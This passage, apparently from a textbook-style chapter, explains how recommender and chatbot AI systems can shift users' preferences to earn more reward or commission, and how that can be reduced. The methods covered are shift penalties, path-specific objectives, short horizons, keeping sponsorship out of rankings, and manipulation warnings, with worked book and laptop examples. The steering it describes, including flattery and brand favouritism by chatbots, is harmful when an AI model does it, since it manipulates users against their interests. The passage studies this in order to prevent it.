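The assistant can also ignore the profile when choosing some recommendations. If it thinks the student likes light laptops, it could choose one of every five suggestions without using that guess. It would then learn more from her purchases, because she would have had an alternative to reject.

Occasional alternatives may not prevent a preference shift, though. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, with a step size of 0.5, showing the user the poorer match once moved her taste from 40 degrees away to 29. Showing her the better match next would return her to about 41 degrees. But if the recommender shows the better match only once in every five recommendations, her taste still ends up within ten degrees of the poorer one. More frequent alternatives would protect her better, but if the profile was right, she would also get more suggestions that don't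 fit her.

### Predicting and penalising shifts

The 2022 study by Carroll and colleagues proposes changing what training rewards. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect records of the lists that users saw and the items they chose.
2. Train a model to estimate each user's preferences over time from these choices. Developers have to supply a rule for how preferences lead to choices, such as the logit rule.
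3. Use the model to simulate how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender before any real user sees it.
4. Train the recommender on the simulated users, and penalise it when their preferences depart from "safe" ones.

Safe preferences here are ones the researchers trust not to be especially harmful. They use two versions: the user's initial preferences, and those she would develop if she saw random recommendations. The distance between her actual and safe preferences is

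Distance = sum over all steps of (value of the chosen item by her actual preferences − its value by her safe preferences)

In the earlier book example, ten weeks of thrillers scored 76 by the reader's changing tastes and 20 by her original ones. If her original tastes are the safe ones, the distance is 56. Varied books scored 50 by either measure, so their distance is zero.

In training, the researchers add the value by safe preferences to the usual score:

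Score = value by current preferences + ν₁ × value by initial preferences + ν₂ × value by preferences under random recommendations

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the safe preferences count. Suppose both are 1 and random books would not have changed the reader's tastes. Thrillers then score 76 + 20 + 20, or 116, and varied books score 150, so changing her tastes no longer raises the recommender's score. The weights need to add up to more than about 0.87 for varied books to score higher than thrillers.

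Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, with these average totals:

| Training | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
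| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

With a long horizon, the penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 but lowered the value under current preferences by about 30 per cent. The researchers trained the penalised recommenders to raise this sum, so the increase shows that the training worked, not that users were better off.

The recommenders in the table trained on the true simulated users, which no company could do with real people's preferences. When the researchers trained long-horizon recommenders on their learned model of the users instead, the penalty still raised the true sum, from 3.36 to 15.52. But their estimate of the unpenalised recommender's sum from the learned model was 7.17, more than twice the true value. The model's estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly, although a worse model's might not.

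A wrong user model could remove the penalty. After the reader has rated eight thrillers 9 out of 10, the model might infer that she always liked thrillers and that the first two were bad books. The recommender would then value the thrillers at about 76 instead of 20 by her "initial" preferences, and treat the change it had caused as new information about what she had always liked.

A wrong baseline can have the same effect. Suppose the developers mistakenly believe that random books would also have turned her into a thriller fan who still rated varied books 5. Thrillers then score 76 + 20 + 76 = 172, compared with 150 for varied books, so the recommender again scores higher by steering her.

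### Removing the reward for changing the user

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a method that gives the system no credit for reward it earns by changing the user. The paper calls a user's preferences "delicate" because developers can't easily specify which preferences the user should have, and a system that tries to change them could do harm.

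A path-specific objective scores each action as if the user's preferences had developed the way they would have under a default action:

Score of action a = expected reward if the system takes action a, but her preferences develop as they would after default action ā

In the book example, the default could be recommending varied books, which leaves the reader's tastes unchanged. Thrillers then score 2 every week, for a total of 20, even though she would rate the later ones 9. Varied books score 50, so the assistant has no incentive to turn her into a thriller fan.

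The assistant can still respond if her tastes change for another reason, such as a friend lending her a good thriller. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, but the path-specific agent takes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent uses the short path.

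Developers can work out the default preferences by simulating a recommender they trust, using a rule for how preferences usually develop, or freezing the preferences at their current values. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three methods in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. Each slowed the drift in readers' interests without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Simulating a recommender, in this case a random one, did slightly better than the other two.

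None of the three stopped the drift, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy was to keep moving recommenders between groups of users, so that each recommender would gain less from the changes it caused. This slowed the drift at first but increased it later, because the moves eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

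The objective therefore protects users only if the changes that the system has no incentive to cause are mostly harmless. Rahman and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, since their chatbots shifted people's priorities without being told to promote any.

Path-specific objectives also depend on the user model and the baseline. If developers freeze a profile that wrongly lists a reader as a thriller fan, the assistant will keep earning credit for recommending thrillers. If they choose last year's recommender as the baseline and it was already turning readers into thriller fans, the new one will earn credit for continuing to do so. Experiments alone usually can't reveal effects over several steps, so developers have to rely on a simulation or extra assumptions.

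### Shortening the horizon

Training only on immediate rewards is simpler because it needs no forecast of the user's preferences and no baseline. In the book example, steering gives no advantage if training counts three weeks or less. But choosing that limit requires assuming how quickly the reader changes. If she came to love thrillers after only one week, steering would produce a total reward of 11 (2 + 9) over two weeks, compared with 10 for varied books.

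Carroll and colleagues' simulation suggests that a short planning horizon helps but is not enough. The short-horizon recommender scored higher overall without a penalty for unwanted preference shifts, but the long-horizon one scored higher with the penalty, probably because it could also plan ahead to avoid those shifts.

A short horizon can also make advice worse. If training counts only the student's rating on the day she buys a laptop, it does little to teach the assistant to recommend one that will last until she graduates.

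### Separating advice from sponsorship

A company can reduce the incentive to steer customers by keeping sponsors out of the recommendation process. For example, the assistant would rank laptops without access to data on which ones earn the company a commission, and advertisements would appear outside the conversation. Developers could check the separation by changing the commissions and seeing whether the recommendations change.

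In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, people chose sponsored books far less often when the chatbot described them neutrally than when it promoted them. But the neutral chatbot still listed sponsored books first, and people chose them significantly more often than chance, so the separation has to cover the order of options as well as the wording. If every sponsored sale earned the same commission, switching from the persuading chatbot to the neutral one would also cut the company's commission income by more than half.

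Disclosure would be easier to implement, but labels on sponsored books and warnings about biased writing suggestions did little to protect people. Warnings about specific replies may work better. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser program, with an animated dog, that monitors a conversation and warns the user when it detects flattery, favouritism towards a brand, or another manipulative tactic. They tested it on 150 people who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used such tactics.

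Participants followed 71.7 per cent of the chatbot's slanted recommendations without warnings, and still followed 53.7 per cent when warned during the conversation. When they also had to respond to each warning in writing, they followed 63.0 per cent, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures. Explaining the tactics before the conversation did not significantly reduce compliance. The study divided 150 people among five groups, so the size of the warnings' benefit is uncertain.

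### Comparing the methods on the laptop example

The cheaper laptop scores 7.2 under the student's own weights, and the lighter one scores 6.8. Suppose the assistant's owner earns a commission on the lighter laptop.

| Method | How it could help her | Extra questions | Cost to her or the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first and wait to name a favourite | She considers her needs before hearing a recommendation | One or two | She waits longer, and may check the advice less carefully |
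| Ask in both orders | Her answers may reveal that she is undecided | One per comparison | Little, apart from the time |
| Make the case for both laptops | She hears why the cheaper one might suit her | None | The answer is longer and gives less guidance |
| Reflective dialogue | She works out how much weight and battery life matter | About 16 minutes of discussion | The suggestions may change her view |
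| Editable profile with expiry | She can remove an old note that she wants a light laptop | One when a note has faded | She repeats some answers |
| Suggestions outside the profile | The cheaper laptop may appear in a list of light ones | None | Some suggestions fit her less well |
| Shift penalty | The assistant gains less by making her care more about lightness | None | It may avoid changes she would welcome |
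| Path-specific objective | The assistant gains nothing from such a change | None | It may still change her as a side effect |
| Short horizon | The assistant gains nothing from changes that pay off later | None | It has less reason to consider her future needs |
| No sponsorship in the ranking | The commission does not affect the recommendation | None | The owner loses income |

It would probably be a mistake for the assistant never to name a favourite. Under the logit rule, the student would pick the cheaper laptop about 60 per cent of the time on her own. The lighter one is worth 0.4 points less to her, so she would lose 0.16 points on average. If she always follows the assistant's recommendation, she does worse than she would alone only if it picks the wrong laptop more than 40 per cent of the time. If the assistant waits until she has answered before recommending one, she still gets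 most of the benefit of good advice.

The training methods don't require extra questions at the time of purchase, but they do require knowing her original weights. Suppose a talk about carrying a bag all day would raise her rating of the lighter laptop from 6.8 to 7.4. Training based only on her later rating would favor recommending that laptop over the cheaper one, which would score 7.2. If training gives equal weight to the value under her original weights, the lighter laptop scores 7.4 + 6.8, or 14.2, and the cheaper one scores 7.2 + 7.2, or 14.4, so training favors recommending the cheaper one. But if the assistant's profile wrongly lists her new weights as her original ones, this method won't protect her, and she may need to correct the profile herself.

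The same penalty would discourage the assistant from telling her about repairable laptops. Adding the scores under her new and old weights, the repairable laptop gets 7.2 + 6.3 = 13.5, less than the sealed one's 14.4. The assistant would get a higher score by never mentioning repairs, even if she would have been glad to learn about them.
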